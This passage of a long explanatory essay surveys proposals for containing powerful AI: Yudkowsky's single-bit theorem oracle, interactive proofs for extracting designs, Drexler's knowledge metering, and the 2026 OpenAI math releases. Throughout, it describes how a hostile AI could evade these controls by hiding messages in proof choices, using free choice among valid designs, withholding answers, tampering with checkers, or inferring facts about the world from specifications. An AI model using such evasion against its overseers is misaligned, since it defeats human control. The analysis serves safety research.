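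People could read the plans and reject the bad ones, but Wentworth thinks they would have to read far too many. Suppose an acceptable plan must meet thirty independent conditions that nobody has written down, and half of all successful plans meet each one. About one successful plan in a billion would then meet all thirty. A reader who spent a minute on each plan would need 2,000 years on average to find one, even without making any mistakes.

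A commenter, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, replied by replacing curing cancer with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster and proving the Riemann hypothesis to founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument as worded applies equally well to all of them, yet chess programs already beat grandmasters without seizing power. Ngo was willing to accept the argument for taking over the galaxy, but asked why it should also hold for curing cancer. Others suggested that a task is safer the easier it is and the less it involves the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at a level of difficulty that includes curing cancer.

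The specification supplies part of the answer by defining the candidates the solver can consider. A chess program's candidates are legal moves. One commenter imagined an unlimited optimiser drugging the grandmaster, but it could do so only if its candidates included actions outside the game. Under the sceptic's post, someone suggested telling an AI to prove a theorem "possibly using resources from the external world". If the candidates are texts, the worst the solver can return is a failed proof, but if they are actions and the objective is that a proof checker displays "valid", tampering with the checker scores as highly as proving the theorem. Another participant proposed a film plot in which the AI enslaves humanity to build microprocessors until the young hero proves the theorem with pen and paper.

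Wentworth's argument therefore depends on a specification whose candidates are complete plans of action and whose objective measures little except success. The candidates in the cancer-cell problem are chemicals, so a solution could be poisonous but could not be a plan to seize a hospital. The problem of getting the drug to every patient is closer to what Wentworth has in mind, because its candidates would have to include ways of dealing with governments and companies.

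People could divide such a goal into narrow problems and connect the answers themselves, but that takes a lot of work. The sceptic had remarked that stating a goal must not take much more work than achieving it some other way. Authors in a hurry will be drawn to stating the broad goal instead.

### A paperclip answer that starts working when someone runs it

Even a single answer that looks harmless can do more than its reader expects. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the LessWrong author Veedrac imagines a text-prediction model that has no desires or memory and cannot plan beyond about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model answers with a short computer script.

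The script prompts the same model for a list of ideas, then prompts it to write code for each one and runs whatever code it returns. A program that tries many ideas in parallel is a good answer to the question, and the model produces it because it has learned to give good answers, not because it has a hidden purpose.

In Veedrac's story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac also describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The script could crash. (As printed, it misspells a variable, so it would send the model an empty idea every time.) It could place dozens of orders for paperclips. Or one copy of the model might detect that the copies were badly coordinated and write code to keep track of time and share results. Later copies might improve that code until the programs had spread across the local computers and were working together to get paperclips.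 The system around the model would then have become an agent, although the model itself had not changed.

A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that Veedrac had presented an intuition as an argument. The final stage of the story does depend on a long series of lucky improvisations, but the first requires only a user who runs code to save time.

Veedrac's model knows a lot about the world, including online shops, computer scripts and the existence of models like itself. A solver without a world model could not write that script from the word "paperclips", but it might produce something similar if the specification asked for it. Suppose the candidates are programs, and the function scores each one on how well it pursues assigned goals in thousands of invented mazes, markets and games. The problem contains no facts about Earth, but a high-scoring program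 would be good at exploring unfamiliar surroundings and getting results there. A checker could confirm the score by rerunning the tests, but would not learn what the program would do on the internet. Whoever connected the program to the internet would give it access to the world that the problem left out. Veedrac's user could refuse to run the script because it was a few lines long and easy to read, whereas the program that won this search might have millions of lines that nobody had written.

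## Theorem provers that answer only formal questions

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes one of the most restrictive proposals for using a powerful AI, in which people receive only a single bit from it, either 0 or 1. Anyone can read a bit, which isn't true of a program with millions of lines. Yudkowsky wrote the piece as a dialogue for Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI safety. A character called Alice keeps restricting a question-answering AI until her critic, Bob, can't name any more dangers.

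In Alice's final design, people choose a mathematical statement in advance and write it in the formal language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a small set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. The AI then searches for a proof. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a checker can verify it mechanically. The checker outputs 1 if every line is valid and the last line is the chosen statement, and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the checker and the proof.

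Destroying the proof prevents the AI from using it to send a message unrelated to the theorem. The proof is a long text that the AI composed, and even a correct proof can include unnecessary lines and have many lines that can go in either order, so the AI could encode a message in these choices. A single bit is too short to carry such a message. If the checker works, a 1 appears only when the statement follows from the axioms, but the AI can still cause a 0 for a provable statement by failing to supply a proof.

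### Bob's complaint

Bob agrees that this system "might actually work" but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He wants a "pivotal" achievement that is large enough to protect people from other, dangerous AIs. He is unmoved when Alice says the oracle could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years.

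Bob makes a better argument, which is that most of his colleagues' work is thinking up the theorems. He speaks for MIRI, the later name of the Singularity Institute, whose researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove. He guesses that the oracle would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but his own field perhaps a week or a month ahead. For example, before anyone can prove that a certain AI will never deceive its users, someone has to define the AI, its users and deception in the language of sets. Writing those definitions is most of the research, and even a perfect proof would not correct a mistake in them.

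Alice then proposes letting the oracle suggest theorems, for example by outlining a framework for building AI and proving something about it. Bob refuses because an AI that chooses its own theorems has many ways to influence how people build the next AI, so his oracle stays safe only if people do the hardest part themselves.

Bob's standard is very high, though, and a yes-or-no answer can matter well outside pure mathematics. According to a comment below the dialogue, the oracle is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good solver for problems such as 3-SAT, so people could also use it for planning or code-breaking. According to another comment, people can recover a solution they haven't been shown by asking whether a solution starts with 1 or 0, then asking about each later digit in turn.

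### Reading a design one bit at a time

The LessWrong post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) develops this suggestion into a method. Its author assumes that a powerful AI may be hostile and asks what people could still achieve by giving it only formal questions.

The method starts with NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a certificate lets a checker confirm a "yes" quickly. "Is there a route of at most 12 minutes?" is an NP problem, because such a route is the certificate. If the AI supplies no certificate, people learn very little, because there may be no solution, or the AI may have failed to find one or refused to give it.

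Suppose a design consists of four bits and three designs meet the specification: 0110, 0111 and 1101. People know only that at least one exists. They could ask these questions:

| Does any valid design start with … | Answer | Known so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0? | Yes | 0 _ _ _ |
| 00? | No | 0 1 _ _ |
| 010? | No | 0 1 1 _ |
| 0110? | Yes | 0 1 1 0 |

Each question determines one bit, so an n-bit design takes n questions, plus a few more if people must first find its length. A one-megabyte design file would take about eight million questions, which a computer could submit automatically.

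The "no" answers are harder to trust. The string 0110 proves that a valid design starts with 0, but no similar string can prove that none starts with 00. If people treated silence as "no", the AI could stay silent at the first question. They would conclude that every valid design starts with 1 and end up with 1101, which the AI had in effect chosen for them.

Interactive proofs solve this problem by having a verifier with modest computing power put a series of partly random questions to a powerful prover that may give false answers. In a textbook example, the prover claims that two wiring diagrams are different, meaning that no renumbering of the parts turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one diagram by coin toss, renumbers its parts at random and asks the prover which diagram it started from. If the diagrams are different, the prover can always tell. If they differ only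 in their numbering, the renumbered copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover has to guess. A false claim survives 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

By 1990 computer scientists had proved that such protocols work for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, however long it takes. Showing that no valid design starts with 00 is one of these problems. In the 2022 proposal the AI acts as the prover, and people see only the verifier's conclusion. The theorem does not guarantee that any AI can solve such problems, and the post's author did not know how much extra work the protocol would create for the prover.

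### Ten bits of free choice

Even after a checker has confirmed a design, it is recovered through millions of questions rather than printed by the AI, because the AI may have picked it from several valid designs. A choice between two designs can carry one bit of information, and a choice among four can carry two. In general, k valid designs leave the solver log₂ k bits of free choice.

If a circuit has ten places where either of two parts would work, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 valid designs, and the solver has ten bits of choice. The checker accepts every valid design, so it cannot detect a pattern in the solver's choice. In the van problem, asking for any route of at most 12 minutes left three routes, or about 1.6 bits, while asking for the shortest route left zero bits.

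Ten bits are enough for the solver to pick the one design in a thousand that has a flaw the specification doesn't mention, though too few to hide a sentence. A million places that each carry one bit would be enough to hide a 125-kilobyte program.

People can remove this freedom by asking a question with only one correct answer. The 2022 post suggests asking for the alphabetically first of the shortest valid certificates. Only one string fits that description, so the AI has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of freedom. The questions in the table have the same effect because they always try 0 before 1. If the AI proves every answer, they lead to 0110 whatever it would prefer.

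The specification gap remains, and asking for the shortest design could make it worse. Such a design omits anything the specification doesn't require, so if the specification's writer forgot to require a fuse, the design will probably lack one. The post's author similarly accepts that algorithms recovered in this way could still be unsafe, even though a hostile AI would not have selected them, for the usual reasons that algorithms people select by a formula can be unsafe.

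### Specifying a machine made of atoms

The post's author thought people could clearly use the method to prove theorems, design hardware and software, find security holes and break ciphers. These abilities would help someone gain money and power, but the author doubted they would be pivotal.

The author's key example is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. Since physics and chemistry follow mathematical laws, people might be able to specify such a machine and a process for making it, then get a design from the oracle. They could use the machines to destroy the graphics chips that others might use to build a dangerous AI. The author admitted being unqualified to judge how hard it would be to write the specification, or how much of the design work it would leave to the AI.

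Much of the difficulty could lie in writing the specification. It would have to cover how the atoms behave at working temperature, what happens when water or a stray molecule gets in, and how existing equipment could make the first machine. It would also need a reliable way to calculate whether a proposed design works. People who could write all of this would already have done much of the engineering, but not all of it, since a chemist can often say what a molecule should bind to without knowing any molecule that does. The AI's search could still be valuable, but only after people had foreseen everything that matters about a kind of machine nobody has built. The more physics they wrote down, the more the solver could infer about the world. The same difficulty arises in Drexler's proposal for engineering design.

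### Withholding an answer

Even if a question has only one correct answer, the AI can still choose not to answer it. Suppose a team asks for drug A, then drug B, then drug C, and plans to make the first drug it receives a design for. An AI that could design all three but answers only the third request has chosen drug C, even though its one answer is correct. Ten questions that the AI may either answer or ignore give it up to ten bits of choice, as many as the 1,024 circuits gave it.

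The AI could also use the time it takes to reply as a signal. People can prevent this by setting a deadline and releasing no reply before it. Withholding answers is harder to prevent, and the post's author called it a potentially fatal obstacle. One suggestion was to run several AIs on problems of different difficulty and stop using any that seemed uncooperative. But unless people can judge how hard a question is, they cannot tell a refusal from an honest failure. Another suggestion was to decide in advance what to ask after each possible response. A team that can do this already knows most of its plan, so people are again doing the thinking.

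A solver without a world model is less worrying here, because it could hardly predict what people will do when they get no answer. The 2022 proposal was meant for a general AI that could know a great deal about its questioners, and it restricts the AI's output without limiting that knowledge.

### Who chose the questions in 2025 and 2026

Mathematicians now have something like the theorem prover that Bob called useless, though without his safeguards. The leading systems are language models that have world models and print whole proofs, so they are evidence of how useful theorem proving is, but provide little evidence of whether Alice's design would be safe. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, warned that mathematical software that is harmless by itself might become dangerous as part of a more general AI system, which could use the software's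 flaws to give people answers that are hard to verify.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the families and special cases for another 27 per cent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

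In earlier tests, outsiders chose the questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems set by the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, with three former medallists grading the proofs. In February 2026, specialists set ten research problems for the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of OpenAI's attempts were probably correct, but one that the company had been confident about was wrong.

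For the October release, OpenAI ran the evaluation itself and, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports, decided which results were significant enough to publish. It did not publish the problems its model had failed to solve. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because these were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model was free to choose its own questions, which Bob refused to let Alice's oracle do.

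Rivalry affected the choice of questions too. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI turned to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems each with a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that its competitor Anthropic had solved at least one.

Bob's argument about finding theorems applies more to his own field than to mathematics as a whole. Mathematicians have spent generations collecting precise questions they cannot answer, so an easy way of finding proofs is valuable to them. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal winner, found that the release dealt with 16 problems he had worked on for years.

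Even with such a stock of questions, people have to know what an answer means. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing papers. SoylentNews recounts that the website listing the problems called them open only because its owner, Thomas Bloom, did not know of a solution. People can also underestimate a result. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing *New Scientist*, reports that outside researchers found that one of the model's proofs contained the solution to a problem about logic circuits that was harder than the one it had been working on.

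### What the checks covered

Much of this work is checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. About 42 per cent of the main results in the October release had a complete Lean proof. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction in two others that depended on it. It revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the number theory papers. He considered seven notable and found that only one had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

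Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to compare that statement with what mathematicians meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translation of a false claim can therefore be provable. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about the most celebrated result, which limits where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's library.

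In Alice's design, people write the statement before the AI begins. OpenAI's practice was looser when it published ten earlier results in August 2026. According to OpenAI's account in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then produced the Lean version. If a model writes both the formal statement and the proof, Lean confirms only that the proof establishes that statement.

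A valid Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe a test in which a user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When the user asked for a Lean version, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

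Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean proofs in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. In one step, the written proof needs a bound on four more derivatives of a function than it controls in the result, while the Lean proof needs five more. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch therefore matters much more to someone who wants to learn from the argument or reuse one of its steps than to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

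OpenAI's work on the Yang–Mills problem came closer to Alice's division of labour. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that the equations of Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, have a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the result. They checked that the formal version, about a million lines of Lean, corresponded to the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to understand the 1,147-page written proof fully. Checking hundreds of less familiar statements this way would take far more work than checking one famous one.

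### Practical results

Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match experiments. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, considers the proof an important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. Leech and colleagues rate the practicality of the zeta function result as "none". The result removes the need for randomness in some algorithms, but the randomized versions are already fast.

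Another result from 26 October may matter more in practice. OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how quickly any algorithm can solve 3-SAT. The hypothesis has implications for database management and computational biology, and OpenAI said that its failure "re-opens questions" about how fast computers could perform such tasks. The disproof is a reason to look for better methods, but it does not by itself make any database faster. e15 reports that companies also hope to sell proofs that a chip or an aircraft's software meets its specification, though such a proof depends on assumptions about the world outside the software.

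Bob's forecast has therefore held up fairly well so far, with large advances in mathematics and little visible effect elsewhere. But a few months is a short trial, since number theory had hardly any practical use for centuries until cryptographers built modern encryption on it.

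## Drexler's proposal for engineering design with controlled knowledge

With Alice's oracle, people have to work out nearly everything about a machine before the AI can help design it. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Eric Drexler (2015), an engineer best known for his early work on molecular machines, described a way for AI to do much more of the engineering with as little knowledge as possible of anything else. Around 1990, he had outlined strategies for managing untrustworthy AI to Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky suggested a write-up, which Drexler says he put off for 25 years.

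Drexler considers a situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, commercial pressure ensures people will use them anyway, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. He proposes an interim measure to gain time, give people experience with the technology and perhaps help them find a lasting solution.

### A learner with almost nothing in it

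Minimum description length (MDL) is a principle for choosing between explanations of data. The best explanation H of data D minimises L(H) + L(D | H), the length of the explanation plus the length of whatever it leaves unexplained. For example, a million digits that run 010101… can be described as "write 01 half a million times", while a million random digits have no short description.

Drexler applies this idea to the AI system itself. If L(A) is the length of the description of a system A, the task is to

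minimise L(A)

subject to A passing every test on a list, after studying a course for each one.

Because the tests come after the courses, a system that must pass a chemistry test doesn't have to start out knowing any chemistry. Stored chemistry would only make its description longer, so the search for a smaller system drops it. The ability to learn has to stay, because the system would fail the tests without it. Drexler compares the result to an infant, who knows no words but can learn any language. (In current machine learning, "distillation" usually means training a small model to imitate a large one, which copies knowledge. Drexler's kind throws knowledge away.)

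An existing AI does the shrinking by rewriting a copy of itself. The tests determine what the copy keeps. If all the courses are in English and study time is short, some English vocabulary might be worth keeping. Drexler also says that a practical description could call ready-made algorithms from a library, each of which would then count as little more than an index number. People would need to examine the library too, because such a reference is short however much the algorithm contains.

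Developers next give each copy of the learner general practice in learning, then teach it a single subject. Drexler calls this control of information "knowledge metering". One copy might become a theorem prover and another a specialist in hypersonic aircraft. A second round of distillation can remove a copy's ability to learn, leaving a fixed specialist.

After each task, the developers can restart the specialist from a saved state, so that it retains nothing from earlier problems. Many web services already keep no memory between requests, and Drexler points out that a fixed starting state makes behaviour consistent and faults easier to trace. None of these controls requires an understanding of the system's internal workings, so developers can use them even when nobody has that understanding.

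### One request for an aircraft

Drexler's appendix describes an engineering system made of such specialists. Suppose an airline wants a 60-seat aircraft that can fly 2,000 kilometres and use short runways.

The airline's engineer talks to a "chat-and-sketch-bot" that has knowledge of her language, her preferences and the vocabulary of aircraft design. She describes what the airline needs, which gives the design process its first facts about the world. The bot turns the conversation into annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria.

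A specification generator converts these into a formal, essentially physical description of the task. This step adds the density of air, the strength of gravity, the length of the runway and the size of the passengers to the problem. If the requirements are ambiguous or conflict, as the diet limits did for beans and squash, a specification explainer reports this to the engineer through the bot, but it cannot report a requirement that nobody has thought of.

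Design generators then propose aircraft, and evaluators score them with the help of a simulation server. The generators use what they learned in their engineering courses. The evaluators set the passing scores, and the server supplies the laws of physics and the data on materials. An error in either would favour any design that exploited it. Generators that received only the scores could work with little knowledge of physics, but the scores would still convey information about how the simulated world behaves. A three-digit score carries up to ten bits, so the scores for 100,000 candidates could convey up to a million bits.

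A curator stores good new designs in a catalogue for the generators to use in later tasks. Restarts don't erase the catalogue, so facts from earlier tasks can enter through it. Drexler would store designs in a compact standard form with adjustable dimensions, which also leaves less room for a solver to hide messages in its choice among valid answers.

Finally, the explainer translates the best design into a form that the bot can present, and the airline's engineer asks for changes or accepts it. The bot does none of the engineering, and the specialists that do it don't know her language. A plan to manipulate her would need both kinds of knowledge, and Drexler's proposal keeps them separate.

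### What an aircraft specification gives away

Drexler acknowledged that some tasks carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. He thought developers could still train specialists that had no direct or implied knowledge of language, politics and geophysics, and that this would sometimes take care but need not always be difficult. The airline's specification is an example of how much care it can take.

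| In the specification | What a capable solver could infer |
|---|---|
| At 11 km, air has a pressure of 22,600 pascals and a density of 0.364 kg/m³, and sound travels at 295 m/s | Air consists mostly of two-atom molecules |
| Gravity is 9.807 m/s² at sea level and 9.773 m/s² at 11 km | The planet's radius |
| Density, stiffness, melting point and price of each permitted metal | Which elements the builders use, and which are hard for them to get |
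| 60 seats, 100 kg per passenger with luggage, cabin pressure of at least 75,000 pascals | How big passengers are, and that they need denser air than there is at 11 km |
| Everyone must get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked | Passengers can move by themselves, and accidents happen |

The first inference starts from the square of the speed of sound times the density, divided by the pressure, which is 295² × 0.364 / 22,600 = 1.40. The theory of gases predicts 7/5 for molecules that are stiff pairs of atoms and 5/3 for single atoms.

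The second inference uses the fact that gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the planet's centre. The radius is therefore 11 / (√(9.807/9.773) − 1), or about 6,330 kilometres. The true figure is 6,371, so two numbers from an aircraft specification are enough to calculate a geophysical quantity, the Earth's radius, to within 1 per cent.

Engineers can hide some of this by describing airflow with ratios, as they often do. Examples are the Mach number (speed relative to sound) and the Reynolds number (roughly, how much momentum matters compared with viscosity). A wing specialist could receive a Mach number of 0.78 and a Reynolds number of 18 million, with no altitude, speed or size. Those two numbers would give it no information about the planet, but it would still need the 1.40, which appears in the equations for fast airflow. Another specialist could design the cabin without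 any information about the wing.

This helps only partly, because heavier seats need a bigger wing and a bigger wing needs more fuel. Some component or person needs enough information about the whole aircraft to make these trade-offs. Restarts don't help much either, because they only stop a solver from building up a picture of the world over many tasks, and this one task supplies everything in the table at once.

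### Dictionaries and falling apples

Drexler is optimistic because many facts are accidents of history, which no amount of intelligence can guess. He asks whether a system that tried to guess a vocabulary would produce a dictionary of Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. The same applies to most of biology, and even chemistry depends on quantities such as the mass of the electron. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) adds that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that includes no language. If a fact F is independent of all the data D that a system receives, then P(F | D) = P(F), however intelligent the system is.

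Yudkowsky's essay *That Alien Message* (2008) is the usual counterargument. He imagines an unusually intelligent humanity that sees the stars flicker, realises that the pattern is a series of pictures from outside their simulated universe, and works out the outside world's physics from very few of them. He suggests that a superintelligence with a webcam might consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

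The two claims are compatible. The frames show the effects of gravity, and a more intelligent observer learns more about gravity from the same frames. But no observer could extract the word "apple" from them, because they don't contain it. The airline's specification likewise contains a lot of information about physics but none about English, if nobody leaves English labels on the numbers.

Facts about human behaviour are harder to control, because so much engineering depends on them. A cockpit specification has to include how quickly pilots react, how many alarms they can follow at once and which ones they tend to ignore. A solver could use that information to get something past a tired engineer. Drexler concedes that it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" what a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world.

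He later gave another reason not to worry, which is that a system optimised for speed and size has no resources to spare for inferences its task doesn't need. This makes an aircraft-design system less likely to infer the radius of the Earth, but the calculation above takes so little computation that efficiency alone would hardly prevent it.

A related worry is that general mathematical ability would carry over to the real world. One LessWrong commenter argued that a system that does well in any mathematical setting must be good at finding efficient representations. Given the position of every atom in the solar system and asked where the Earth will be in a year, it would replace each planet with a single point. The same skill would let it model the real world, so a system superintelligent in mathematics would become superintelligent in practice. Another commenter objected that a system has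 to give up generality to gain efficiency, and that a model made of points is no longer general.

The objection seems weak, because a system can model orbits with points and chemistry with atoms. But the original argument shows only that skill carries over, and a skilled system still lacks facts. Drexler's distilled learner has general skill by design, so it would use any leaked fact very well, which is a good reason to remove a specialist's ability to learn before giving it real work.

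### Combining the parts

Drexler also concedes that his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine safe specialists into a system with capabilities that nobody can contain. Even a system that follows his engineering template exactly could be unacceptably dangerous. The template is a form of means–ends analysis, which GPS used to choose its rules, and Drexler says that such analysis spans a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning.

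Drexler's diagram of the aircraft design system would also fit a system that plans election campaigns, with generators that proposed speeches instead of wings and a simulation server that predicted voters' responses instead of airflow. Only the courses, the specification and the simulator would differ. The safety of the aircraft system therefore comes mostly from what people leave out of these three, and only partly from its division into components.

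The proposal also depends on an AI to carry out the distillation, and a hostile one could hide its plans in parts of the learner needed to pass the tests. Drexler replies that the process could replace a complicated structure with a simpler one that does the same job, without anyone understanding the old one. This works only if the AI that writes the replacement is honest. If necessary, he would go back to a saved version from before any problem arose and develop it again along a different path. That assumes AI systems learn to improve AI before they become dangerous agents, or that careful development can ensure that order. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which published the report, described the range of safe applications as an open question.

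### The fusion reactor

Even if the solver never learns anything dangerous, its users still have to tell it what counts as harm. Participants in another LessWrong discussion argued about this using the example of a fusion reactor. The original proposal was for an AI that plans only within a limited region, such as a warehouse full of construction robots. Its goal would be to build a machine that takes in water and produces helium and electricity.

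A critic asked why the AI wouldn't build a battery and a leaking balloon. People would notice that quickly, but they might not notice a working reactor that leaks radiation. An AI that considers only what happens inside the warehouse has no reason to care about people outside it. The user can add a limit on radiation, but the critic said this leaves the user to do the work. The critic then asked about toxic chemicals, waste heat, magnets strong enough to disrupt nearby electronics, escaped self-replicating machines, and a second, worse AI.

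Drexler's aircraft system has a milder form of the same weakness. It produces a design for people to read, and they would reject a battery and a balloon at the sketch stage. They could still miss a less obvious gap in the specification, such as the lack of a noise limit, which would leave the aircraft too loud for people who live near the runway.

A defender of the reactor proposal replied that people could give the AI much smaller tasks and check each result. For example, they could ask it to design a reactor that will probably work, then to build the auxiliary power system from a given set of parts. To keep the reviewers alert, another AI could slip in designs with obvious sabotage, as airport screeners are sometimes shown a fake gun on their monitors. The defender thought this could cut the labour by a factor of a thousand.

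The critic answered that small tasks have absurd solutions too. Told to move a box across a laboratory, the AI might detonate a nearby explosive, which would leave most of the box on the other side. Specifying a task for such an AI means ruling out every senseless plan, whereas a person doing the task needs only one sensible plan. The defender suggested training the AI mainly to imitate people, since they don't use explosives to move boxes. The critic agreed that this would be fairly safe, but thought the AI would be only about as smart as the people it copied.

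They also discussed an electricity substation for the reactor, which the defender would have requested as "nothing special, design it like a warehouse". The critic replied that there is always something special. There might be sensitive electronics next door, heavy snow in winter, coolant pipes that need space, a side of the site that trucks can't reach, or a colony of bats that dislikes ultrasonic tools. Even so, the critic expected that such a system would fail the first ten times and then become mostly competent as people corrected it.

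Narrow tasks limit the harm that any single answer can do, and large engineering projects already divide their work this way. The remaining harms tend to come from how the separate designs interact. If the reactor's magnets disrupt the substation's controls, both designs may have met their specifications, and only someone who looked at both could have seen the problem. The saving in labour is therefore more believable for the second reactor than for the first. The defender's own best example was an AI that watched people complete a prototype and then built another.

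### Knowledge added back in

In 2019 Drexler described a version of the engineering system that could catch some of these omissions. His new report presents advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of a single agent. He still lists knowledge metering and restarts among the available controls, but argues that a system can have a narrow task without narrow knowledge. For example, a machine translator benefits from knowing about history, sport and chemistry, but it only turns one text into another.

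In the revised engineering system, the evaluators also apply constraints that are "tacit and general". Drexler proposes training models of human approval on news, fiction, advice columns and court records, and using them to flag considerations the user has overlooked. Such a model might have flagged the radiation, the noise and possibly the bats.

To do so, it would have to know a great deal about people, which the 2015 design was meant to keep out of the engineering. Drexler would keep this knowledge in a separate component, and he argues that a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have. But an approval model does have information about people, and each time it rejects an aircraft, the design generators could learn a little about what people notice and object to, much as they learn physics from the simulator's scores. The revised system is less likely to leave out a requirement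 but depends more on the barriers between its components.

Drexler doesn't claim that oversight solves everything, and he warns that systems which give people what they think they want can still do enormous damage. He adds that competition may favour systems that are merely seductive. *Book Review* (2019), a Slate Star Codex post on the report, notes that human researchers would still have to apply what the services discovered, and predicts that automating every part of AI research would be an odd project and nobody's first choice.

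The AI industry has since partly adopted restarts, but not the metering of knowledge. A typical chatbot begins each conversation from the same state, apart from any saved notes about the user. But its developers trained it on a large part of the internet, so it starts with the vocabulary, politics and geophysics that Drexler wanted to leave out. A single model also does many jobs that he expected separate services to do.

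Drexler's later work is mostly about how to organise systems that know a lot. In one paper, he argues for replacing a single opaque agent with "open agencies", in which people guide the work and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published in January 2025, claims that people don't have to trust systems smarter than themselves. In March 2025, Drexler proposed in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, developing "deeply integrated knowledge" faster, which is nearly the opposite of metering knowledge. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective on two years of articles, says that structured workflows can steer superintelligent capabilities without autonomous agents that have their own agendas.

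*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide by someone who has read him for more than a decade, says that he describes what people could build, without quite predicting or prescribing what they will build. According to the guide, he thinks many safety properties could come from the design of the whole system more than from the alignment of each component. The guide also notes that he says little about when people would want agents anyway, or about how a world full of such capable systems might go badly wrong.

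## Verified software and the assumptions outside the proof

Drexler's aircraft system needs a simulator to judge its designs because nobody can prove that a wing will fly. A computer program is a formal object, so people can prove how it will behave, and in formal verification they write these proofs in a form that a checker can confirm. Formal verification suits a solver without a world model better than most engineering does, but researchers have spent years finding out where verified programs still fail.

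A proof about a program p has the form

A ⇒ S(x, p(x)) for every permitted input x.

A program's specification relates each input to the outputs that would be acceptable for it. A proof that the program meets its specification assumes that the processor follows its manual, the libraries work as described, the disk keeps what the program writes to it, and the proof checker has no serious bugs. The proof covers every input, while testing can try a few million. But the proof doesn't establish that these assumptions are true or that the specification describes what people wanted.

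### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks a solver for a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. It is also about the shortest such program and the easiest to prove correct, so a solver may well find it first.

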